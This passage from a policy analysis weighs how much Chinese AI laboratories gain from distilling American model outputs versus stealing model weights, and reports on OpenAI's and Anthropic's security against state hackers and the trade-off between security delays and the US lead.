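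Some researchers think distillation matters much less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. This view has good technical support, because much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its successes. Copied answers help to start this process, but the later gains come from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model without any examples of reasoning to start from, and it worked, though less well. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, and may distil mainly because it is cheaper.

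Companies on both sides of the argument have a stake in it. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have come close only through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation, and it would benefit if governments stopped the last two. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's architecture.

Chinese model releases over the next year may help settle the argument. Chan expects limits on distillation to slow the smaller updates between major releases, and limits on rented chips to slow the major releases. If the smaller updates keep arriving on time in 2027 while the major releases slip, compute matters more than access to the outputs of American models. If the smaller updates slow down first, distillation contributed more than the sceptics believe.

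Distillation suggests that a follower short of chips can stay about half a year behind the leader by copying, but cannot get ahead that way. A thief of weights would do better at first, because he would get the whole model without training one. He could also take unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query and so cannot distill. Making distillation harder would therefore raise the value of theft.

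### How well the companies guard their weights

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly rated at or just below RAND's third security level, which implies that their defences can deter criminals and other non-state hackers but may not stop a sophisticated operation by a government such as China's. This is worrying because chip limits hinder spy agencies less than any other thieves.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at the third level. Anthropic had already admitted in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.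 This admission is more convincing than an outsider's rating because the company had reason to sound secure.

Rosen said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the models. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Their security has become more urgent since American officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software that can break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. A thief who could read them would not need a large data centre to benefit.

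Chip limits therefore complement guarding weights but are a poor substitute for it. They reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model at scale, but they also make theft more attractive, because a thief who lacks the chips for a training run can steal the weights instead. ChinaTalk asks whether the November rule will lead to more attempts to steal weights, and says the rule has made good security at American laboratories more important.

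Rosen thinks the measures needed to guard the weights could slow the companies' work. Suppose they delayed each new model by a month. A theft on the day a model was finished could shorten the American lead by about six months, so considering only the lead, the delay would be worthwhile if it prevented a theft that had more than a one in six chance of happening. The threshold may be lower. If Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, delays to American models would slow the Chinese laboratories too, and the United States would lose less than a month of its lead for each month of delay.
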